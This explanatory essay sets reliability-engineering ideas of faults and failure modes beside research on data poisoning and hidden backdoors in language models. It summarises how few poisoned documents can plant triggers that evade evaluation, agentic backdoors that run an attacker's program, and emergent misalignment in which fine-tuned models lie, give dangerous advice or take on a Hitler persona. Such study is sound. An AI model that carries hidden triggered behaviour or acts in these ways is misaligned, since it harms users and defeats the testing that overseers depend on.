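# Hidden triggers from small changes in training data, and whether AI failures can be predicted

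## Failure modes, hidden faults and trained models

A machine-learning model can handle almost every input correctly and still go wrong whenever one particular phrase appears. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a text was positive or negative in tone. The researchers added 50 examples of their own to the training set. Afterwards the model frequently labelled texts containing the name of a certain film character as positive, whatever else the texts said. None of the 50 examples mentioned the name, so searching for it would not have found them. Testing the model on ordinary texts that didn't mention the character would have given a tester no reason to reject it.

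Engineers who build aircraft, cars and chemical plants also deal with defects that stay hidden until a rare circumstance triggers them. Their methods assume that people can list, test for and bound a system's possible failures in advance. It is much less clear that anyone can do this for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give reliability and security researchers one set of terms. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. A *failure mode* is the particular way in which the service goes wrong.

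Suppose a billing program has one line that mishandles leap years. That line is the fault, and it may have no effect for three years. On 29 February the program computes a wrong date, which is an error, and once that date reaches a customer's invoice, the service has failed. The failure mode is wrong content delivered on time. If the program had stopped and sent no invoices, it would have failed in a different mode, which is easier to notice.

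In their 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error. Plant engineers more often use the term *latent fault* for a defect that is already in the system but has not yet caused a failure. Avižienis and colleagues use "activation pattern" for the input that makes a dormant fault active, such as the date in the billing program or the film character's name in the tone-judging model.

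Faults also differ in their causes. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from degradation, such as a bearing wearing out or a seal hardening. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Morgan (2018) found these definitions mystifying and thought the first one incomplete, since stray radiation can flip a bit in memory. The boundary is a little untidy, but the main distinction is sound and matters in practice, because replacing a part fixes a failure caused by wear but not one caused by a design error.

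According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, the standards committees chose to include random failures in the probabilistic analysis and leave out systematic ones, because engineers could fix a systematic fault permanently once it had been revealed. That approach works well enough for a fault that appears early and does little harm the first time.

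A trained model does not wear out. If it goes wrong on a certain phrase, the cause is a fault in the model that every exact copy shares, which engineers call a systematic fault.

### What "predictable failure" means to an engineer

Engineers say that pressure-relief valves fail predictably, in a fairly specific sense, even though nobody can predict the day a particular valve will stick.

A relief valve on a vessel opens when the pressure gets too high. It has only a few failure modes: it may stay shut when it should open, open when it should not, or leak. Operators have records of how often each of these happens, so they can put an upper bound on the rate. They can notice trouble early by removing the valve during a shutdown and testing it. When something looks wrong, people or automatic controls can bring the plant to a safe state, with the vessel vented and the heating off.

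Electronic protection systems follow the same pattern, as John Brazendale of the UK's Health and Safety Executive explains in the ILO Encyclopaedia, an occupational-safety reference work whose text dates from 1998. A sensor detects the dangerous condition, a small computer processes the signal, and an actuator opens a valve or cuts the power. Designers work to a target for the chance that the system fails to act when needed. In the draft standard he describes, this chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the least demanding level, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the most demanding. To find latent faults, technicians run "proof tests" that exercise the whole system, at intervals ranging from one month to more than four years depending on the design. The drawback of building a system to err towards the safe state is that it often shuts the plant down unnecessarily.

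Engineers usually reach the stricter targets by duplicating parts. If two valves each fail to open once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million demands. But two valves with the same wrong spring will stick under the same conditions, so the second adds almost no protection. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The ILO Encyclopaedia article gives a software example, in which a mistake in the specification makes both duplicated parts fail at the same moment, and treats failures of this class as the limiting factor on how safe such systems can get.

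Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and concluded that a system that fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but without warning. People can guard against a failure they expect, even a fairly common one. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "fail-controlled" for a system that fails only in modes its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent.

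### How a model gets its behaviour

A model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its parameters, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

Before training, the model's parameters and predictions are more or less arbitrary. Training works through examples in batches. For each example, the computer compares the model's prediction with the text that actually follows and calculates a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the right continuation a low probability. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, shifts all the parameters a small step in the directions that reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly,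 Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained from scratch, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion word-pieces of text. Developers take most text of this kind from the public web.

After this long first stage, called *pretraining*, the model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which might show it following instructions or declining harmful requests. This second stage, called *fine-tuning*, adjusts the model's existing parameters by the same mechanism.

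Nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. People choose the training examples, the loss and the general structure of the model's calculations, and training produces the rules, if there are any. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, contrast today's generative models with older expert systems, which reasoned with explicit rules that a person could inspect. A modern model can print reasoning steps, but Pan and colleagues point out that these may not match the process that produced the answer.

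This makes faults much harder to find. A patient reviewer of the billing program can find the bad line and see that it is bad, but the tone-judging model has no such line. Whatever makes it treat a film character's name as praise is somewhere in its parameters, in numbers that look like all the others. There is also no full specification to check the model against. The loss measures how well the model fits the training examples, but it does not settle how the model should treat inputs unlike any of them.

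### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means changing training data in order to change what a model learns. The poisoner may want to make the model worse in general or, more troublingly, to plant a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a deliberately planted response that appears only with its *trigger*, the input or circumstance that sets it off. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the planted behaviour to appear dependably when the trigger is present, and the model to keep its normal behaviour and abilities otherwise. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, the backdoor is hard to find, and they note that the usual evaluations can miss it.

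Conventional software has long had something similar. Avižienis and colleagues list logic bombs and trapdoors among the malicious faults in their taxonomy. A hostile developer writes these into a program for later use. A logic bomb consists of code, and somebody needs access to the program to put it there, whereas getting text into a model's training data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

We also need a wider term, because a model can react badly to a narrow set of inputs without anyone having intended it. A *hidden response* is any behaviour of a trained model that appears only with its trigger, whether or not someone planted it. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a fictional but plausible case. A company trains its driverless taxis to brake for human faces close to the windscreen, and its engineers test the feature by stepping in front of moving cars. Then a concert tour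 puts a singer's printed face on the sides of city buses, and taxis across the country start braking in traffic. The tests were honest and the cars passed them, but nobody had thought to include printed faces.

Much of the technical literature leaves such accidents aside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, has separate entries for data poisoning and backdoor poisoning but excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker. That is reasonable for a security document, but failures with and without an attacker look much more alike to an engineer who has to list the ways a system might fail, because in both cases the model has a failure mode missing from the list.

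### The argument from hidden responses

The worry that AI fails in ways people cannot anticipate predates the current generation of models. Steinhardt (2022), in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, described a thought experiment in which a model behaves as its designers want throughout training but differently once in use, though he doubted that events would happen exactly as he described. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that people's errors cluster around things they know they are bad at, whereas a language model's errors are scattered across topics and made with full confidence.

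The point about confidence needs some updating. Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, rate their own confidence after each task. In the recent models, stated confidence matched the actual success rate noticeably better than in many of the older ones. But on one of the two sets of tasks, confidence had become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. They did not test deliberate attacks, so their results do not show whether a model's confidence would drop when a planted trigger appeared.

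Put together with the engineering requirements, the concern about hidden responses becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critical systems must have foreseeable failure modes.
2. A small change to the training data can add a failure mode to a model.
3. Normal operation does not reveal the added failure mode.
4. Inspection and retraining do not reliably expose it or remove it.
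5. So the failure modes of learned systems are not foreseeable in the sense that critical systems require.

Premise 2 has the strongest support. Wallace and colleagues needed 50 examples for a small task, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for a well-made backdoor, if ordinary users rarely type the trigger.

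The experiments give mixed evidence on premise 4. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviour survived standard safety training, and some of that training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. However, when Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, one of their backdoors slowly weakened. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on what "reliably" means, and on how much reliability a given use demands.

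Premise 1 is plausible but hard to state precisely. Large conventional programs contain undiscovered faults, and according to Avižienis and colleagues, most of these depend on rare combinations of circumstances. Aircraft fly with such software, so the standards for critical software cannot require a complete list of hidden faults. If they require something less from ordinary programs, a trained model might be able to provide it too.

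The argument also has a gap, because its premises concern the model while the requirement concerns the whole system around it. A relief valve protects a vessel even if nobody has listed every reason the pressure might rise. A similar guard around a model could limit the damage from an unforeseen failure mode, as long as an independent device can measure the dangerous output. Such a device could detect an excessive dose or speed, but probably not a plausible false statement in a maintenance report.

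## How a small change in training data creates a hidden response

Training lowers a model's average loss over all its examples, so anyone who adds examples changes what the training aims at. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the new aim as a sum of two parts:

total loss = clean loss + λ × triggered loss

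The clean loss covers the ordinary examples. The triggered loss measures how far the model is from the planted behaviour on examples that contain the trigger, and λ (lambda) sets how much the triggered loss counts toward the total. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, but for one who can only add documents to the data, λ roughly equals those documents' share of the data, which may be a few parts in a million.

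The second part can still shape the model despite its tiny weight, λ, because when the trigger never occurs in the clean data, the two parts score the model on different inputs. Neither the clean loss nor the triggered loss depends on how the model responds to the other's inputs, so a model with enough parameters can get both nearly as low as either could go alone. λ then affects how quickly the model learns the planted behaviour, and matters much less for whether it learns it at all. If the ordinary and poisoned examples instead called for different responses to the same inputs, the model would learn the ordinary response, because those examples carry far more weight.

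Backdoor attacks began with classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) credit Gu and colleagues with introducing these attacks in the 2017 BadNets paper. In the basic version, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and relabels them with a category they choose. The trained model then assigns any input with the trigger to that category. Also in 2017, Chen and colleagues blended the trigger into the input.

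### A unit that stays silent on ordinary inputs

A neural network consists of many small calculations called units. A common kind of unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold, and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols, it computes max(0, w·x − b), where x is the inputs, w the weights and b the threshold.

One such unit is enough for a perfect backdoor in a toy model. Suppose the model scores the tone of reviews from three features: praise and complaint, each from 0 to 1, and a trigger feature that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The original model's score is praise minus complaint, and a positive score means a favourable review. The backdoored model also has a unit with weights 1, 1 and 10 on the three features and a threshold of 4, and the unit's output is added to the score.

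| Input | Praise | Complaint | Trigger | Original score | Unit's output | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly review | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hostile review | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Hostile review with trigger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 | 7 | 6.2 |

Without the trigger, the weighted sum cannot exceed 2. Subtracting 4 leaves a negative number, so the unit outputs exactly zero. The two models therefore give the same score to every ordinary review, and a tester could not find a difference by comparing them on any number of ordinary reviews.

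More training on clean reviews would not repair the model either. On a clean review the unit's sum is well below zero, so changing its weights or threshold slightly would leave its output at zero and the loss unchanged. The *gradient*, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter and guides each training step, is therefore zero for every parameter of this unit, so training does not change them.

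If the model already had a feature that detected the trigger, a single weight on it would be enough to create the hidden response. That feature would always be zero on clean data, so the weight would never affect the clean loss. Without such a feature, the model needs a threshold, because the parts of a real trigger often appear separately in ordinary text. Suppose the trigger is three common words together. A unit that gives each word a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 2.5 outputs 0.5 when all three words are present and zero when only one or two are. Later calculations can multiply that 0.5 into a large effect, so the model can react to the exact trigger and ignore partial matches.

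Training sets these numbers in a poisoned model. Early on, many units respond a little to all sorts of inputs. Poisoned examples strengthen some unit's response to the trigger. When that unit causes mistakes on clean examples, training on them weakens its response to everything else. Once the unit stops responding to clean examples, they no longer change it.

In a large model, unlike the toy unit, a planted response probably involves many units, and training on clean text keeps changing the earlier calculations that supply their inputs. Many training procedures also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the data. The toy unit shows that a perfectly hidden response is possible, but a response in a real network may appear without the trigger or weaken during training.

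### How far the clean model has to move

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that even a linear model, which only multiplies features by weights and adds up the results, can fit both parts of the loss. The proof takes the weights that are best for clean data and adds a small multiple of the trigger's pattern. If the trigger has strength α, a multiple of 1/√α is enough, because it shifts the triggered score by an amount proportional to α × 1/√α = √α. At a strength of 10,000, the weights move by only a hundredth of the pattern, but the score shifts by a hundred times the pattern's squared length. As the trigger gets stronger, the triggered loss approaches zero while the weights approach the clean optimum. The proof assumes that the best clean weights ignore the trigger's pattern.

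Weak triggers are harder to plant, but a network's ability to learn new features makes it easier. Seddik and Seddik worked out exact results for a single unit that can respond to the square of a feature. If the model's features stay fixed during training, an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the feature adapts to the data, the trigger only needs to be about three times as strong, because the unit turns into a detector for the trigger. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is at most proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving that share cuts this small side effect to about a quarter.

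These results assume idealised data and a feature that lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik used ordinary training to find the feature, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum, so assuming perfect alignment seems tolerable. Experiments on small image collections agreed with the theory. But the theory assumes unlimited data and deals only with shares of the training data, so it can't be used to calculate how many documents it takes to create a hidden response in a language model.

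### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a hidden response. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens, or word-pieces, per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

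The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but the researchers could measure it without any fine-tuning. They used *perplexity*, which is high when a text is improbable. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely candidates. On 300 test passages, they compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant the text was noticeably degraded.

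The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when it used 250 poisoned documents, but it failed in every model when it used 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest.

The results differed between model sizes. In the curves Anthropic published with its account of the study, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 after 250 poisoned documents, and the three larger ones with rises of roughly 400 to 520. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460, so doubling the number of poisoned documents brought the models' results closer together without making the gibberish any worse in the larger ones. The curves for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models stayed low until the model had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents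 and then climbed steeply, so an attacker with only 100 documents would run out just before the steep rise.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Souly and colleagues found that the percentage of training data an attacker controls hardly affected whether the attack worked. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text and the attacker would need to supply more of it.

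The toy unit helps to explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Clean examples that never activate the unit don't change it, so a thousand more of them between two poisoned examples do little to undo the effect of the first, even though they lower the overall percentage of poison. The response builds up each time training pushes the parameters towards it, and the number of pushes depends mostly on how many poisoned examples the model sees.

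In a second set of experiments, the team continued training a half-trained open model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia series, with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of these poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

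There was one exception: when the researchers packed more poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but they left testing this to later work. Training averages over a batch before it takes a step, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch produce one step, while fifty in separate batches produce fifty smaller ones.

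The results on step size fit this idea. When GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 80% at the largest step setting, but the smallest setting required 90. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only when the amount of clean data changes, and other training choices can change it several times over.

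Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues think this may offset some slight dilution by clean data, which could partly explain why the result was flat across model sizes. But dilution was weak even when size stayed the same. They took three checkpoints of the Pythia model, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches, and trained each on a few batches of entirely poisoned text. All three learned the behaviour strongly after four batches, although the last had seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

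The number 250 does not carry over to other behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that made a model issue hidden tool calls, which are calls to other software that the user did not ask for. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Success became common at around 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, much less than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Near the boundary, success depended on the run's random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

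*SilentCall* also found that clean examples kept the models from showing the behaviour without the trigger when they outnumbered the poisoned ones. With too many poisoned examples, the behaviour appeared even without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden. An attacker can therefore add too many poisoned examples as well as too few. This matches the toy model, in which clean examples keep a unit inactive on inputs without the trigger.

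### Precision and decay

Souly and colleagues used two further measures to check how precisely the models responded to the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger.

They tested both in fine-tuning experiments, which included a more harmful behaviour than gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The datasets contained between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. For the language-switching behaviour, the attack passed 80% success at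 between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so about one in fourteen similar phrases also activated the backdoor. In the Pythia experiment with fully poisoned batches, clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell, then recovered quickly when the researchers resumed training on clean text. This clean training made the backdoor harder to notice because fewer similar phrases activated it.

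The response to the real trigger faded more slowly, over at least 1,700 further steps in the Pythia models, and the speed depended on how the poison was mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when the poisoned examples all came at the start, a long run of clean fine-tuning brought the success rate close to zero. The toy unit would never have decayed like this, so real backdoors evidently share enough of the model with ordinary behaviour for clean training to disturb them. Souly and colleagues could not say why some backdoors last longer than others.

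### The limits of the result, and later tests

In the models they trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues planted only backdoors that produce gibberish, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They did not put the models through realistic safety training. A small simulation of it, using a few thousand examples at most, removed most or all of the language-switching behaviour. Showing that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining is therefore a long way from showing that they can plant a dangerous one in a finished assistant.

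Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for part of that step in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. All the later training used clean data, including examples of safe behaviour. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program the attacker chose.

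At the largest size, 92.7% of test requests led to the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt was lower, but an attacker whose target uses the agent every day gets many attempts. The trigger in that test was an ordinary-looking kind of file path. With a string of rare characters in the input as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. Documents that described the trigger and its effect in plain prose generally worked better than sample conversations that showed them.

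Hu and colleagues' main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, about 100 million, which is some 240 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Some attacks also succeeded with 0.0005% of the tokens poisoned. That is roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study, but Souly and colleagues measured a more dependable effect. Hu and colleagues' largest model was also smaller than Souly and colleagues', so their results don't cover models above 13 billion parameters.

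The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of poison, success over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models recovered better. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training may remove a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger, because it is more likely to affect the preference. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

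### A trigger without any unusual words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so a filter that looks for odd strings of characters would not catch it. Language models have to keep track of each word's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Information about length is therefore available inside the model for any text, and training can attach a response to it.

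The researchers fine-tuned models to sort news articles by topic, and poisoned the data so that articles of a certain length went into one fixed category. With ninety poisoned examples, the attack had an average success rate of about 91%. It worked in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on tasks other than sorting news. Wen and colleagues also planted behaviour that starts once a conversation passes a certain length, so a user could set it off without anyone typing a trigger.

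The researchers then tested which signal the model was using. They fed a poisoned model short articles, keeping the text the same throughout but altering the position numbers so that the words appeared further apart. At double spacing, the model put 81.7% of the articles into the target category, and at triple spacing it put all of them there. Adding the same constant to every position changed nothing, and neither did adding padding that the model ignores. The response depended on the apparent distances between words.

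The two parts of the training objective do conflict for length triggers, because ordinary data include correctly labeled articles of every length, some of which meet the trigger condition. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the condition, the success rate fell to 78% for a trigger at one exact length but stayed at about 95% for a trigger covering every length above a threshold. A few contradictory examples can damage a narrow trigger, but they have less effect on a broad one because it has more poisoned examples spread across its range.

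The models also learned a blurred boundary, so inputs one token longer or shorter than the target sometimes produced the planted response. Their response changed gradually with input length, unlike that of the toy unit, which switches sharply between no output and a large one.

### What "no observable effect" means

A poisoned model is often described as showing no observable effect until the trigger appears. This is exactly true of the toy model, but for a trained language model it means that researchers compared the poisoned model with a clean one on particular measures and found no difference they could distinguish from noise.

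Some of these comparisons are quite thorough. Souly and colleagues ran one poisoned Pythia model on eight standard tests, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. Over many runs, Hu and colleagues' largest model averaged 58.5% on general tests after poisoned pretraining and 58.3% after clean pretraining. The harmful command never appeared on one set of ordinary tasks, and appeared in at most 0.06% of samples on another. But the tests left out the trigger by design and covered only a small part of what the model can do.

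Other measures do show differences between clean and poisoned models. In MetaBackdoor, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.7 percentage points on news articles but by about 5.6 points on a broad test of general knowledge. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that some poisoned models showed the planted behaviour even without the trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and found that perplexity on clean text rose steadily with the share of poisoned data. They studied general corruption of the data, at larger shares than backdoor attacks need. If perplexity also rises when only a few parts per million of the data are poisoned, the increase is probably too small for ordinary tests to detect.

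Most of these comparisons also need a clean copy of the same model, which a developer or buyer rarely has. On one test of school science questions, the original Llama model scored 95%, the version with poisoned fine-tuning scored 75%, and the version with clean fine-tuning scored 50%. Fine-tuning itself caused the drop, and the poisoned version lost less than the clean one. Someone with only the original and poisoned models would have seen a large change but had no way to tell what caused it.

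These are all measurements of a model's outputs, but Wen and colleagues also looked at the numbers inside the network as it processed a text. In the clean model, information about the text's length was clear in the early stages of the calculation and faded towards the end, as the model settled on a topic. In the model with the length trigger, this information did not fade in the same way.

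## Hidden responses that the training data do not show

Each of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues added to their training data contained both the trigger and the gibberish. The documents were hard to find among billions of words, but anyone who read one would have seen that something was wrong. Reading the data helps much less if every example is harmless and the trained model still misbehaves in a situation that none of them mentions.

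Betley, Cocola and colleagues produced several such cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small datasets about narrow subjects and then asked it about other things.

One dataset consisted of 208 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through these examples, the model behaved as if the current century were the nineteenth, even on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

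Two similar datasets had similar effects. One used the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and the model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The other taught the model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and its answers to political questions then became partisan in Israel's favour. Someone reading the bird list would have predicted old bird names, and perhaps a slightly old-fashioned tone, but probably not that the model would get the number of states wrong.

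### Triggers that appear nowhere in the data

Betley and colleagues also wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs about personal details that match Hitler's biography. Each detail is harmless and fits many other people. After training on the pairs, GPT-4.1 nevertheless combined the details, took on a Hitler persona, and became broadly *misaligned*, meaning that it behaved in ways that go against what its developers and users want. The researchers then gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary examples. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used the format and normally otherwise, even though the training examples in that format contained no bad behaviour.

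In an *inductive backdoor*, the training data contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Betley and colleagues built one from the Terminator films. In the first film, set in 1984, the robot has malevolent goals, and in the sequels the same actor plays a robot with benevolent ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on the good robot's goals. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the bad robot's goals. It could only have learned the link between the year and those goals from its earlier training.

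The researchers' second inductive backdoor used strings of digits with a number hidden at a fixed position. Each number stood for a US president, and the model learned to act like that president. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data to test whether the model had learned the rule. The model learned it in some training runs but not in others, though the runs differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance level to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the jump.

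These effects also occur in models other than GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on open models, and Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced an inductive backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

A trigger can also be partly visible in the data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes coding models trained to insert security flaws when there were signs that they were working alongside other AI agents. The researchers kept five kinds of sign out of the training data and tested the models on them. A model trained on a broad range of other signs inserted flaws at a rate of 97.6% by one measure and 66% by another, while a model trained on a narrow range reached only 18.5% by the first measure. The broad dataset was also larger, so the difference could be due to variety, quantity or both. A complete list of the triggers in the broadly trained model's data would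 still have left out triggers that worked almost every time by the first measure.

### Why the model learned more than bird names

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, which combines how well a hypothesis predicts the data with how plausible it was beforehand:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood* and the second is the *prior*. The comparison is between three personas the model could have after fine-tuning: its usual modern one, one that is nineteenth-century on all subjects, and one that is nineteenth-century only when the subject is birds.

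Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the modern persona would give an archaic bird name one time in ten, and the broad and narrow nineteenth-century personas would each do so nine times in ten. Each example then multiplies the odds of either nineteenth-century persona against the modern one by nine. After 208 examples the combined factor has 199 digits, so the modern persona is practically ruled out. But the broad and narrow personas predict the bird data equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, however many bird examples are added.

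Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favours the broad persona because fine-tuning penalizes complexity. They cite work by Turner and colleagues on models trained to give bad medical advice, in which misbehaving only on medical questions required larger parameter values than misbehaving generally, for the same fit to the data. A short fine-tuning run also mostly has to reuse what the model has already learned, and GPT-4.1's pretraining data presumably included many nineteenth-century authors, but not writers who adopted a nineteenth-century persona only when discussing birds.

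Under the same formula, adding ordinary modern answers to questions about other subjects should favour the narrow persona, because such answers are likely under that persona and unlikely under the broad one. The odd behaviour should then appear only in answers about birds, which would turn a conspicuous change into a hidden response. The Hitler experiment fits this pattern, since the persona appeared only with the special format when ordinary examples made up most of the data.

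Betley and colleagues say that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and that this is different from being able to predict them. They offer no general theory of which datasets will have which effects, and think that one may be hard to find. The explanation is weak because it depends on a prior that nobody knows how to calculate for a real model. If GPT-4.1 had changed only its bird names, the same formula would have explained that too, with a higher prior for the narrow persona.

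### Emergent misalignment

The bird experiment grew out of an earlier discovery. In 2025, Betley and a different group of co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for programming help, without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code, and that its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness was 47.4%. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

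Emergent misalignment isn't confined to one model or company. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test of two GPT and two Qwen models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. The researchers asked each of the original study's eight open-ended questions 30 times, and alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

A security expert could see that this dataset is bad, but would have had little reason to expect a model trained on it to praise Nazis. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping training early enough can prevent the wider misalignment from insecure code, but with reckless medical advice, the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

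Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the same eight questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Then they added an instruction to write each answer in a format resembling the code examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

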